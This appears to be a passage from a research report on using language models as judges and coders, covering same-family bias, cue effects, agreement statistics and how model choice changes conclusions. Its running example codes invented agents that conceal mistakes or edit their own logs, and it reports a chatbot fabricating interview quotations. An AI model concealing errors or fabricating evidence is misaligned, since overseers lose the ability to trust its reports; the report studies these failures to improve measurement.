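|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
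| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | about 6 |

The common statistic in the last column compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. This can overstate favouritism. Qwen's judge gave Qwen 62.0% and the other families an average of 46.0%, but much of that 16-point gap reflects quality, because the other judges also preferred Qwen's answers, giving them 54.4%. The statistic can also hide favouritism, as it did with Yi, whose judge gave Yi about the same support as it gave the other families even though the other judges rated Yi's answers much lower.

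Across the four families, the common statistic closely followed the strength of the answers (a correlation of 0.95). Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge. The preference remained when the researchers accounted for human ratings of the answers, although the two raters often disagreed.

Familiarity may partly explain the preference. Each word or word fragment in an answer was, on average, about twice as probable to a judge from the same family as to the other judges. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

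Results for newer models are mixed. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three current judges score 90 texts written by models from their three families on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than expected from their quality and the judge's overall severity. Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than expected, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own family's 0.28 points lower.

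Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten models each choose sets of 20 story elements from the same list of 200. The models then scored all the sets without knowing which model had chosen them. Most gave their own choices higher scores, but this preference vanished once the researchers accounted for quality and severity and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between the sets, with at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. This is compatible with the familiarity explanation, because the models had not written the story elements.

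All of these experiments asked judges to assess quality. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) argues that coding avoids the problem because it only classifies texts, and that a model can therefore code its own answers. That is plausible for a code such as "mentions the deleted file", but less so for "honest", which requires an evaluation.

A same-family preference directly affects the comparison when the conditions are two models from different families. It should mostly cancel out when they are two prompts given to the same agent, as in the invented experiment, unless one prompt moves the agent further from its family's usual style.

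### Hints about the condition or hypothesis

A coder's prompt may reveal which condition a transcript came from, what the researchers expect to find, or both. An expectation about B can increase the measured difference between the two conditions only if a label or the text itself shows which transcripts come from B.

There is good evidence that labels can affect scores. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues described each set of story elements either as the judge's own selection or as another language model's. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had actually made the selection, and all ten judges gave higher scores under it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, the same label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility.

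Popov tested a subtler cue by changing only the filename given with a document, for example from "Document" to "Document_from_Claude". Three judges scored four human-written documents under six filenames, 152 times each. The average effects were at most about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, but some effects on individual documents were much larger. Naming a rival company's model in the filename raised the score Claude gave an article about chess by 0.77 points and lowered the score it gave a teaching assignment by 0.11. Subtracting the average effect from every score therefore wouldn't remove the bias.

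Telling a judge what its verdict will lead to can also change the verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three older judges assess 1,520 fixed responses with or without a sentence about the consequences of the scores. The largest shift was in one judge's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on subtly harmful responses, which fell from 33.1% to 23.3% when the judge was told that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. The judge's written reasoning never mentioned the added sentence.

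Most of the other shifts were smaller, and 14 of the 72 comparisons went in the opposite direction. Subtly harmful responses were the most affected, so the same sentence could still distort a contrast if one condition produced more such responses.

There is little evidence on how telling the analysing model a hypothesis affects its analysis. The closest experiment is in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Nine models described short animations of moving triangles, and three judges scored how much intention each description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5. The judges' original prompt included an expected score based on human averages. Zhang and colleagues removed the expected score and had the same descriptions rescored. For animations meant to suggest that the triangles had thoughts and feelings, the average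 fell from 2.46 to 2.31, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

This is only partly reassuring, because the expected score was a human benchmark, not a prediction that one condition would score higher than another, and both versions of the prompt told the judges which type of animation they were scoring. None of these experiments varied whether the judge knew which condition the researchers expected to score higher, so the size of that effect remains unknown.

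### Neutral summaries of opposed positions

A summariser can add its own tone as well as its own meaning. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, had 13 open models summarise groups of news articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and scored the summaries on five measures of fairness.

One measure of fairness was the share of sentences with a neutral tone. That makes sense for a news digest, but not for a researcher who wants to compare how outlets cover a politician. If left-leaning articles criticise the politician and right-leaning ones praise them, a neutral summary may represent neither side.

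Another measure, closer to what such a researcher needs, compares the sentiment towards the most frequently mentioned people and organisations in the summary with the sentiment in the articles. This was the hardest measure to improve. Huang and colleagues tried four prompts that asked for fairness in different ways, and had a judge choose the fairest of several summaries, but neither approach made much difference. The prompts also made the summaries mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles.

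Even when their tone was neutral, the models gave too little space to centrist perspectives and too much to partisan ones. A summary could therefore soften the language of a dispute while exaggerating how divided the sources were.

Larger models were generally fairer than the smallest ones, but the best overall results in each family came from a medium-sized model: Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters (the largest version had 27 billion), Llama 3 with 8 billion (the largest had 70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion (the largest had 72 billion). These results depend on software that classified the tone and political leaning of the summaries, and the software's own framing may have affected its classifications.

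### When one model codes everything

Human coders have expectations about what they will find, and they too might read a polite concealment as tactful disclosure. Nakamura and colleagues argue that coders disagree because the text or the codebook is ambiguous, not because some are people and others are models. They therefore predicted that a clearer codebook would increase agreement among people and between people and models.

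A clearer rule would probably help any coder with the polite messages. But the Caltech results suggest that better instructions correct only some of a model's errors. Nakamura and colleagues' argument is also about disagreement between coders, so it doesn't apply when every coder shares the same reading.

When one model codes everything, its reading affects the whole dataset. Suppose instead that three people divide the transcripts at random, and only one of them mistakes polite concealment for disclosure. On average, they would report concealment in 9.7% of A and 24% of B, a difference of 14.3 points instead of the model's 3. If all three also coded a shared sample, they would disagree about the polite messages, which would alert the researchers to the problem. A single model provides no such check, and running it again would probably produce the same reading.

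Using several models helps only if their readings differ. In Popov's second experiment, judge models from three companies all scored the same texts lower, by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average, when the filename named a language model instead of a person. Averaging the three models' scores would leave this bias almost unchanged.

But it is easier to test how framing affects a model than how it affects a person. Researchers can give a model the same transcript with a different definition or label, and it will have no memory of the earlier version. People who have already seen the label can't code the transcript again as if they hadn't.

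## What human qualitative coding already teaches

Social scientists have coded interviews by hand for decades, so they have had time to learn how coding goes wrong. They designed their remedies, such as written codebooks and independent second coders, for human coders. Whether those remedies work on a language model depends on whether it makes the same kinds of mistakes.

### Fixed and emerging codes

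In deductive coding, coders apply a codebook that researchers wrote beforehand. In inductive coding, coders develop the codes while reading, as in the thematic analyses described earlier.

In the invented experiment, a deductive coder would start with the codes "fully disclosed", "partly disclosed" and "concealed", while an inductive coder would create codes while reading. After 400 transcripts, the inductive coder might find an agent that had edited its own log, add a code for it, and have to check the first 400 again for the same behaviour. Inductive coding can find behaviour that nobody anticipated, but it makes conditions harder to compare because the codes keep changing. Researchers who want both advantages can develop codes on a sample of transcripts, then apply them unchanged to the rest.

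### How human coding goes wrong

Coders disagree most where categories have unclear boundaries. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), two experienced coders sorted 150 interview answers by the speaker's most important unmet need. The answers were set in a refugee camp but were synthetic, to protect real refugees. The codebook had nine categories and a rule for one hard case: if discrimination keeps someone from getting medical treatment, the need is "inclusivity", not "medical treatment". The coders still disagreed about eight answers, mainly over "inclusivity" and "other". Such disagreements show which definitions need work.

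A coder's standards can also drift over time. After a hundred blatant concealments, a mild one may no longer seem worth marking. Suppose a coder in the invented experiment reads all of condition A first and catches 90% of the concealments, then reads all of condition B and catches only 70%. With no false alarms, the coder reports concealment in 9% of A and 21% of B, a difference of 12 points when the true difference is 20. Shuffling the transcripts would spread the drift evenly, so the coder would catch about 80% in both conditions and report a difference of about 16 points. Shuffling doesn't make the coder more accurate, but it turns differential error into equal error, which can't create a difference where none exists.

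Expectations can have a similar effect. A coder who knows that the prompt in B is supposed to make the agent deceptive may read the agent's ambiguous messages less charitably. Hiding the condition from the coder (blinding) reduces this risk but may not remove it. If the agent is noticeably warmer under B, an attentive coder will probably work out after a few dozen transcripts that there are two groups, and may guess which one worries the researchers.

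Another failure is neglecting cases that contradict a theme. Once researchers believe that reassuring prompts make agents hide their mistakes, they notice and quote the passages that fit. The 600 transcripts in B where the agent disclosed everything under the same prompt are less quotable. Five vivid examples of concealment could all be accurate and still mislead readers. The traditional remedy is negative case analysis, in which researchers search for contradicting cases and revise the theme until it accounts for them. Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, warn that relying too much on automation can lead to "premature closure of interpretation", which makes this search less likely.

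### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers usually check coding by having two people code the same texts independently and measuring how often they agree. Raw agreement can be very misleading when a code is rare. If two coders each mark 5 of 100 transcripts as concealment, but only one transcript is on both lists, they still agree on 92% of the transcripts.

| | Second coder: concealment | Second coder: no concealment | Total |
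|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: concealment | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| First coder: no concealment | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 of the 100 transcripts, which sounds good. But almost all of that agreement concerns transcripts that neither of them marked. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

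Chance agreement is what we would expect if each coder had marked the same number of transcripts at random. Both would then mark a given transcript with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and neither would mark it with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Adding these gives 0.905, so:

kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

The coders agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance. But kappa is very unstable with so few marked transcripts. If the lists had shared two transcripts instead of one, kappa would have been 0.37.

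Some researchers consider kappa too harsh on rare codes. Marston and colleagues mention an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For these two coders, estimated chance agreement is 0.095 under AC1 and 0.905 under kappa, so the AC1 score is 0.91 while kappa is 0.16. Both scores are correctly calculated from the same table. But a safety researcher wants to know whether the coders can find the same concealments, and they agreed on one of the nine transcripts that either of them marked. Publishing the four counts in the table lets readers see this.

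Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is also about 0.16 here. Unlike basic kappa, it works with any number of coders and with missing codes, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. Marston and colleagues follow the convention that 0.80 or more is reliable and that values from 0.67 to 0.79 support only tentative conclusions.

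### Agreement bought by simplifying

A threshold like 0.80 gives researchers a reason to simplify their codes. Suppose two coders read 200 transcripts from the invented experiment, 100 from each condition. They agree on all 120 full disclosures. Each codes 40 of the remaining 80 as partial disclosure and 40 as concealment, but they disagree about 30 of those 80. They agree on 85% of all the transcripts, but alpha is 0.73, below the threshold.

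If the team merges the two codes into "not fully disclosed", agreement rises to 100% and alpha to 1. But the same merge hid the 20-point difference in concealment earlier, so the perfectly reliable coding can no longer show that difference.

The score can also rise without any change to the codes. If the team treats the three codes as evenly spaced points on a scale, alpha counts confusion between neighbouring codes as a minor error, and the same coding scores 0.88. But the coders are no better at separating partial disclosure from concealment, which is the distinction the experiment depends on. Calculating alpha separately for each code would show the problem, because it is only 0.53 for concealment.

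### When coders agree and are wrong

When two coders give different answers to a yes-or-no question about a transcript, one of them must be wrong, so coders who disagree on 8% of transcripts have an average error rate of at least 4%. But high agreement doesn't prove that coders are accurate, because two coders who agree on every transcript may have made the same mistakes.

Training can produce this second kind of agreement. Suppose the coders disagree about polite concealments such as "do look through it when you get a chance", and their supervisor rules that these count as partial disclosure. Their kappa will rise, and both will make the mistake that hid most of the contrast in the previous section.

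Marston and colleagues point out that a model can also match human codes for the wrong reasons, for example by reacting to keywords. They cite an earlier study in which a model confused hypothetical events with ones the speaker had experienced. A coder that looks for words such as "deleted" may agree with people on most of A and B but wrongly code "I would tell you if I had deleted anything" as a disclosure. High agreement on one set of texts therefore doesn't show that the coder will do well on texts with different wording, and an experimental condition can easily change wording.

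### Measurement or interpretation

All of this assumes that a transcript either contains concealment or doesn't, so a coder can be right or wrong. Many qualitative researchers reject that assumption in their own work. The best known are Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, whose 2006 paper on thematic analysis became a standard reference. They now advocate a reflexive version of the method, in which researchers acknowledge their personal standpoint and reflect on how it affects their interpretation of the texts.

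In a 2023 article that Glessmer (2026) quotes, Braun and Clarke treat the researcher's subjectivity as a resource and "reject the notion that coding can ever be accurate". On this view, a second coder who assigns different codes has not made an error, and a high kappa mainly shows that two people have learned to interpret data in the same way. Braun and Clarke call this interpretive work "Big Q" and distinguish it from "small q" research, which uses qualitative data but aims at objective description. Researchers who calculate kappa usually work in the small-q tradition, which treats coding as measurement.

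In December 2025, the two joined Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, an open letter from 419 researchers in 32 countries. Their main argument is about consistency: reflexive analysis requires a subjective researcher with a position of their own, so handing it to a model contradicts the method. Glessmer (2026), who supports the letter, lists its three grounds:

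- Generative AI is incapable of making meaning.
- Qualitative research should be done by humans.
- The technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter out toxic content.

The signatories describe the last of these as more ethical than methodological, but connected to the others. They call generative AI "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", according to *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, a critical opinion piece in Times Higher Education by the founder of a company that sells AI analysis.

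Several researchers have replied, mostly accepting some of the concerns but not the ban:

- Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, compare generative AI to the software that qualitative researchers already use to organise their codes. They consider it legitimate if the researcher stays in control and uses it critically.
- Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the worries about meaning, bias and the environment. But Greenhalgh thinks the debate should be about who has authority over the interpretation, and separates analysis led by AI from analysis led by people.
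- Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026), in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object that generative AI is not a single method. It includes many different models, and researchers can inspect and configure some of them.

De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, makes the most far-reaching objection. The letter's title refers only to reflexive research, but De Paoli quotes a passage stating that qualitative research in general "should remain a distinctly human practice". De Paoli considers this a philosophical claim that no experiment could settle. He proposes asking instead whether a system's results are close enough to a human analyst's, following Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether machines can think with a practical test.

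That test is unlikely to persuade the signatories, because they reject closeness to another analyst as a standard even for people. It suits researchers who treat coding as measurement, but agreement doesn't establish validity for them either. Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025) raise an objection that applies whichever side is right: there are no shared standards for coding with generative AI, and most studies leave out essential details such as the model, its settings or the prompts.

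An experiment that compares two conditions has to treat coding as measurement. A researcher who reports that concealment rises from 10% to 30% is making a claim that can be true or false, so they can't also hold that coding is never accurate. But the reflexive tradition is right that coders can agree because of their training and not because of the text. Its methods also suit an earlier stage of the experiment well, when researchers read the transcripts and decide what should count as concealment.

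### People and models on the same texts

Recent models can apply a fixed codebook well. Marston and colleagues tested 46 configurations of 20 models on the refugee-camp answers, giving them the same category definitions as the two human coders. Each configuration coded every answer seven times, and the researchers compared its most common code for each answer with the final human code. Where the two coders had disagreed, a lead researcher had chosen the final code.

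Of the 46 configurations, 32 reached an alpha of at least 0.80. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.922, close to the 0.938 between the two people. Alpha rose substantially when models reasoned before answering, from 0.606 to 0.815 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 0.733 to 0.868 for the open model Gemma 4 31B. When the best models were wrong, they usually chose a need that the speaker had presented as important but not as the main one.

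Comparing 0.922 with 0.938 understates the gap between the model and the people, because the first figure measures agreement with the final standard and the second agreement between two individuals. The two people disagreed on eight answers. If the lead researcher sided with one of them each time, they differed from the standard on an average of four answers each, or 2.7%. Gemini differed from it on 7.4%. This comparison favours the people, since their own codes made up most of the standard. The study comes from KoboToolbox, which offers AI coding in its data-collection software. A Claude model helped to write the test answers.

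Models have done worse at developing codes than at applying human ones. Marston and colleagues cite a study of medical-education transcripts in which GPT-4o applied a human codebook with 96% agreement and an average kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 created its own codes for the study, 31% matched the human ones, 26% were reasonable alternatives and 42% were judged unreasonable.

In the blind comparison from *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, four experts judged codes for 24 interview passages about software engineers' well-being. They chose the model's codes 61% of the time, which seems to suggest the opposite, but the experts differed widely in their preferences.

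| Evaluator | Chose the model's codes | Chose the human codes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 4 | 13 | 11 |

Without the first evaluator, the model's share falls to 38 of 72, or 53%. The researchers had also refined their prompt through eight versions, while the human codes came from an earlier project. They suspect the model's codes won partly because they were more polished and easier to read.

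In a separate evaluation, the same experts scored another set of model codes from 1 to 4 on eight criteria. The models did best at explaining why they had chosen a passage (3.21) and worst at balancing its surface meaning with its implied meaning (2.59). The experts warned that a persuasive explanation could make a weak code look better than it was, which is a risk for anyone who checks a model's coding by reading its justifications.

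Whether people or models code better may depend on how difficult the text is. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, people did better on difficult sentences and models did better on easy ones. Three experts and six small open models each coded 15 sentences, and the experts then rated all the codes from 1 to 5. For a sentence about asking a voice assistant for the weather, models suggested codes such as "weather forecast", close to the reference code "weather". The experts wrote "functional usage", "device feature" and "voice command".

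The human codes for that sentence are not obviously worse. They describe what the speaker does with the device, which may matter more than the weather in a study of voice assistants. The study can't establish a general rule because it used 15 sentences, its three raters were also the coders, and alpha was only 0.2. If the pattern holds for current models, their errors would be concentrated in any condition that made an agent's reports longer or more evasive.

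The worst result for a model comes from another paper led by Jowsey, the open letter's lead author. De Paoli reports that Jowsey and co-authors had Microsoft's Copilot analyse five public collections of interviews in September 2024, including one with 12 parents and 21 practitioners. The original researchers had found ten themes covering both groups. Copilot produced eight, all about parents, so its themes could not be used to compare the groups. Of the eight quotations it gave as evidence, seven were fabricated and one was altered.

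De Paoli blames the study's design, because the researchers gave Copilot a whole dataset at once, asked for every stage of the analysis in a single prompt, and made little attempt to improve the result. De Paoli compares this to eating the raw ingredients of a cake instead of baking them first. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions about what models can do, especially since the test is now more than two years old. But it is less reassuring about actual use, because a researcher in a hurry might well use a chatbot this way.

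### What carries over to models

Some of the old failures affect models just as they affect people, while others shrink or take a new form.

| Failure | What happens with a model coder |
|---|---|
| Unclear category boundaries | Carries over. A vague definition leaves the model to set the boundary, as it would a person. |
| Drift | Shrinks if the model codes each transcript separately, but can return when the provider updates the model. |
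| Expectations about the result | Changes form. The model can't build up a suspicion over many separate prompts, but a hint in the prompt affects every transcript. |
| Neglect of contradicting cases | Carries over, and may get worse if nobody reads the transcripts. |
| Agreement bought by simplifying | Carries over. Merging codes raises a model's agreement with people just as it raises agreement between people. |
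| Fatigue and careless slips | Shrinks. |
| Fabricated quotations | Largely new, and less common in recent models. |
| The same error in every copy | New. |

Fabrication is probably the easiest of these to catch, because a text search will show whether a quotation appears in the transcripts. Baker and Barany (2026) observe in *Foundations of thought about artificial intelligence for qualitative research* that newer models are more likely to oversimplify or misunderstand a text than to make something up. That is an improvement, but a text search can't detect an oversimplified code.

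The evidence on drift is mixed. In the study by Marston and colleagues, the reliable models gave each answer the same code in all seven runs, which few people could match. Mistral Large 3, one of the weakest models, gave a third of the answers two or three different codes. In *Qualitative Analysis and Large Language Models*, a talk given with Leslie Carr, Halford describes using chatbots to analyse 14,000 comments from an employer's staff survey and getting different answers to the same question about the same data. Carr adds that results also change between model versions, which researchers can't control.

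A model update is most dangerous when it comes between the coding of two conditions. If researchers code condition A in March and condition B in May, and the provider changes the model in April, they have the same problem as the human coder who read all of A first. Marston and colleagues tested all their models within three days to reduce this risk. Researchers can also code both conditions together in random order, or use an open model whose files they have saved.

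The most serious new failure is that copies of a model share their errors, as the polite concealments illustrated. Baker and Barany compare using a model to working with a master's student, whose work also contains mistakes. They note that a model's flaws may differ from a person's, but that we wouldn't expect every student to make the same errors either. The comparison is reasonable when judging a single coder, but it fails when researchers want a second opinion, because another copy of the model, unlike another student, mostly can't provide one.

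Kim and Mitchell provide the clearest evidence that coders can agree closely and still code badly. They had two copies of GPT-4o-mini apply 20 codes to texts from education, law, sociology and medicine. The agreement between the copies was above 0.85 for every code, which would be excellent for two people. Kim and Mitchell also compared the coding with the datasets' existing labels, using the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a coder finds most of the relevant texts and wrongly flags few others. The scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.89 and averaged 0.68, so the copies agreed almost perfectly even on codes they applied very poorly. In cases where the copies disagreed or at least one was undecided, the average was 0.60, not much lower. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and some of the existing labels may be wrong, but copies of a stronger model would also agree about whatever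 mistakes it still made.

Suppose two people code 1,000 transcripts for concealment, and each makes 100 mistakes independently of the other. On average, they will both be wrong about 10 transcripts, and exactly one of them will be wrong about 180. Checking their disagreements will uncover 180 of the 190 transcripts with at least one error. In practice, people find the same texts difficult, so checking disagreements will uncover fewer errors. Two copies of a model that make the same 100 mistakes will have no disagreements to check, and their kappa will be 1.

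## How model and prompt choices change conclusions, and what human coding can repair

Copies of one model share their mistakes, but a different model or a reworded prompt will produce partly different ones. Two careful teams could therefore code the same transcripts with the same codebook and reach opposite conclusions. *Large Language Model Hacking*, which Joachim Baumann and colleagues released in September 2025, measured how often this might happen. The title alludes to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, but the study also covers researchers who reach a wrong conclusion by accident.

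### Testing 2,361 hypotheses

Baumann and colleagues gathered 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science datasets. One task was to decide whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. People had already labelled the texts, and the researchers had 18 models label them again, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

They then drew up 2,361 hypotheses. For each one, they split the texts from a task into two groups to compare whether a label was more common in one than in the other. Some groups were based on information about the texts, such as whether a manifesto was Conservative or Labour, and others on keywords, such as whether a tweet contained "Trump". The two groups correspond to conditions A and B in the invented experiment.

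For each hypothesis, the researchers ran the same significance test on the human labels and on the model's labels, and took the human result as correct. A conclusion based on the model's labels could be wrong in three ways:

- It could be a false positive, where only the model's labels show a significant difference.
- It could miss an effect, where only the human labels show a significant difference.
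- It could reverse an effect, where both show a significant difference but in opposite directions.

GPT-4o's labels were wrong in 26.3% of cases where the human labels showed no difference and in 36.0% of cases where the human labels showed one (31.7% missed it and 4.3% reversed it). The overall error rate is the average of these two rates, about 31%.

| Labels from | Wrong overall | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
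|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6% | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.8% | 26.9% | 32.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3% | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% |
| Random guessing | 52.6% | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% |

The smallest models were barely more useful than random labels. The best were much better, but a researcher who used them unchecked would still have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

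This definition of a wrong conclusion is strict. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, this counts as a missed effect, although the two results are almost the same. Such cases account for many of the errors, since false positives approached 70% when the human result was close to the threshold. But errors were also common far from the threshold. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant result in the right direction, the size of the difference was off by 41% on average.

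### Why models missed more effects than they invented

All 18 models had a higher rate of missed effects than of false positives. This is probably because errors that are equally common in both groups only shrink the differences between them, which can push a real difference below the threshold for significance. Random labels are the extreme case, since an analysis using them would miss almost every real effect but rarely produce a false positive.

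False positives mostly require errors that are more common in one group than in the other. GPT-4o's labels produced them more than three times as often as random labels did, which suggests that its errors often depended on the group. For several models and tasks, Baumann and colleagues also found that the model's labels led to more wrong conclusions than human labels with enough random errors added to match the model's accuracy.

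### Why human agreement didn't predict the risk

The study found no significant correlation between human agreement on a task, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and the rate of wrong conclusions, so high agreement doesn't show that a task is safe to automate. Wrong conclusions come from how a model's mistakes are distributed between two groups, which alpha doesn't measure.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. To get reliable human labels, the researchers had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. As a result, alpha was exactly 1 for most of the tasks where they could calculate it, which left little variation for measuring a correlation. The study therefore can't show that agreement is uninformative. It does show that perfect human agreement doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because some tasks with an alpha of 1 still had high error rates.

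A model's accuracy was a somewhat better guide, since more accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions. But for one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 and still gave the wrong conclusion half the time. Error rates also varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on tasks such as identifying political ideology.

Prompt style seemed to matter little. Whether a prompt was brief or detailed, and whether it included examples, accounted for less than 1% of the variation the researchers could explain. However, they could explain only 15% of the total variation, and rewording a prompt could still change individual results.

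Researchers can easily manipulate a result by choosing the model and prompt that produce it. Among about 100 combinations of model and prompt, at least one gave a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference. For hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Limiting the choice to the seven best models still allowed a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses with no difference. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit publicly to running their analysis on a model that doesn't exist yet, so that they can't choose a model for the result it gives.

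### Do newer models solve the problem?

The newest models in the study, from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, date from spring 2025, and GPT-4o is older. The 31% figure is therefore out of date as an estimate for current models. More recent studies are narrower, but they show that the problem persists.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4, on three datasets that people had fully coded. They used one dataset to estimate whether Republican or Democratic legislators post more uncivil tweets. The human codes gave a negative estimate, meaning that Republicans posted fewer. All ten combinations of model and prompt gave a positive estimate, and eight of these were statistically significant. Checking the result with several of these models would therefore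 not have revealed the error.

The problem was less severe in the other two datasets. GPT-5.5 closely matched the human result on whether newspaper articles conveyed a political threat, while some other models overstated or understated the trend. On negative campaign advertisements, every model coded fairly accurately, but while the best ones matched the human result, others exaggerated it. The severity of the problem therefore depends heavily on the task, and researchers can't easily judge it without coding the data by hand.

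Studies without human codes can still show whether a conclusion depends on the choice of model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three frontier models estimate how exposed occupations are to AI, using the same scoring guide and job tasks. The models' average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. When they used the scores to estimate AI's effect on local labour markets, one model's scores gave a significant negative effect and another's a non-significant positive effect.

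Sometimes the choice of model changes only the size of an effect. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an experiment on teaching students to write scientific arguments, using eight open models to score the essays. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.11 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.22 with Gemma 3 27B. With any of the models, researchers would have concluded that the teaching helped, but a school comparing its cost with its benefit could have decided differently depending on which model scored the essays.

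### Dividing the error among its sources

To reduce this instability, researchers need to know where it comes from. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) provides a method, called total evaluation error, for estimating how much of the uncertainty in an average score comes from the items, the prompts, the judges and repeated runs. The method also accounts for interactions, such as a judge being unusually strict about particular items. Researchers estimate these parts by running a small pilot in which every judge scores every item with every prompt several times.

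Messing applied this to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models give unsafe answers in categories such as hate speech and self-harm. Three judges scored 141 answers from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance (the square of the standard error) of the average safety score.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
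| Some judges are stricter than others overall | 43.8% |
| Items in the same category differ | 20.8% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the prompt's wording | 12.4% |
| Everything else | about 6% |

The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%. Three judges are too few to estimate precisely how much judges differ in general, but the result didn't depend on any one of them, because the share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever judge Messing removed. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%, so running the same judge again would have achieved almost nothing.

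### Why ordinary confidence intervals miss it

An ordinary confidence interval reflects only the variation from item to item, which shrinks as researchers add items. Leaving out prompts and repeated runs, the variance of an average score is roughly:

item variance ÷ N + judge variance ÷ M + item-by-judge variance ÷ (N × M)

N is the number of items and M is the number of judges. Adding items reduces the first and third terms but not the second. With one judge, all of the judge variance remains no matter how many items there are, and the ordinary interval does not include it.

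Suppose 30% of the transcripts in a condition contain concealment, and different judges report rates that vary around 30% with a standard deviation of three percentage points. If a researcher uses one of these judges on 1,000 transcripts, the ordinary 95% interval extends 2.8 points either side of the reported rate and contains the true rate only about 61% of the time. With 100,000 transcripts, the interval shrinks to 0.3 points either side and contains the true rate only about 8% of the time.

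The same thing happened with real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Messing had judges score the same pairs of answers. With 2,000 pairs, the ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one prompt contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 pairs. In the safety benchmark and a study of political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

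An experiment that compares two conditions is partly protected from this, because a judge's strictness cancels out if it is the same in both. Messing's method has no term for a judge treating one evaluated model differently from the rest, so it doesn't account for strictness that differs between conditions. A researcher using the method for a comparison would need to add one.

### What averaging over judges leaves behind

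Averaging over several judges reduces the part of the error on which they differ. If one judge is too strict and another is too lenient, their errors partly cancel out. In Messing's safety example, using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Going from there to five prompts and eight repeated runs would cut the standard error by only another 5% and raise the cost to 120 times the original.

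*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating several judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. This takes no more scores than using a single judge. In a test where five models judged one another's answers to 80 questions, three different models came first, depending on the judge. When a single judge scored everything, the winner differed from the full panel's choice 51% of the time. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20%.

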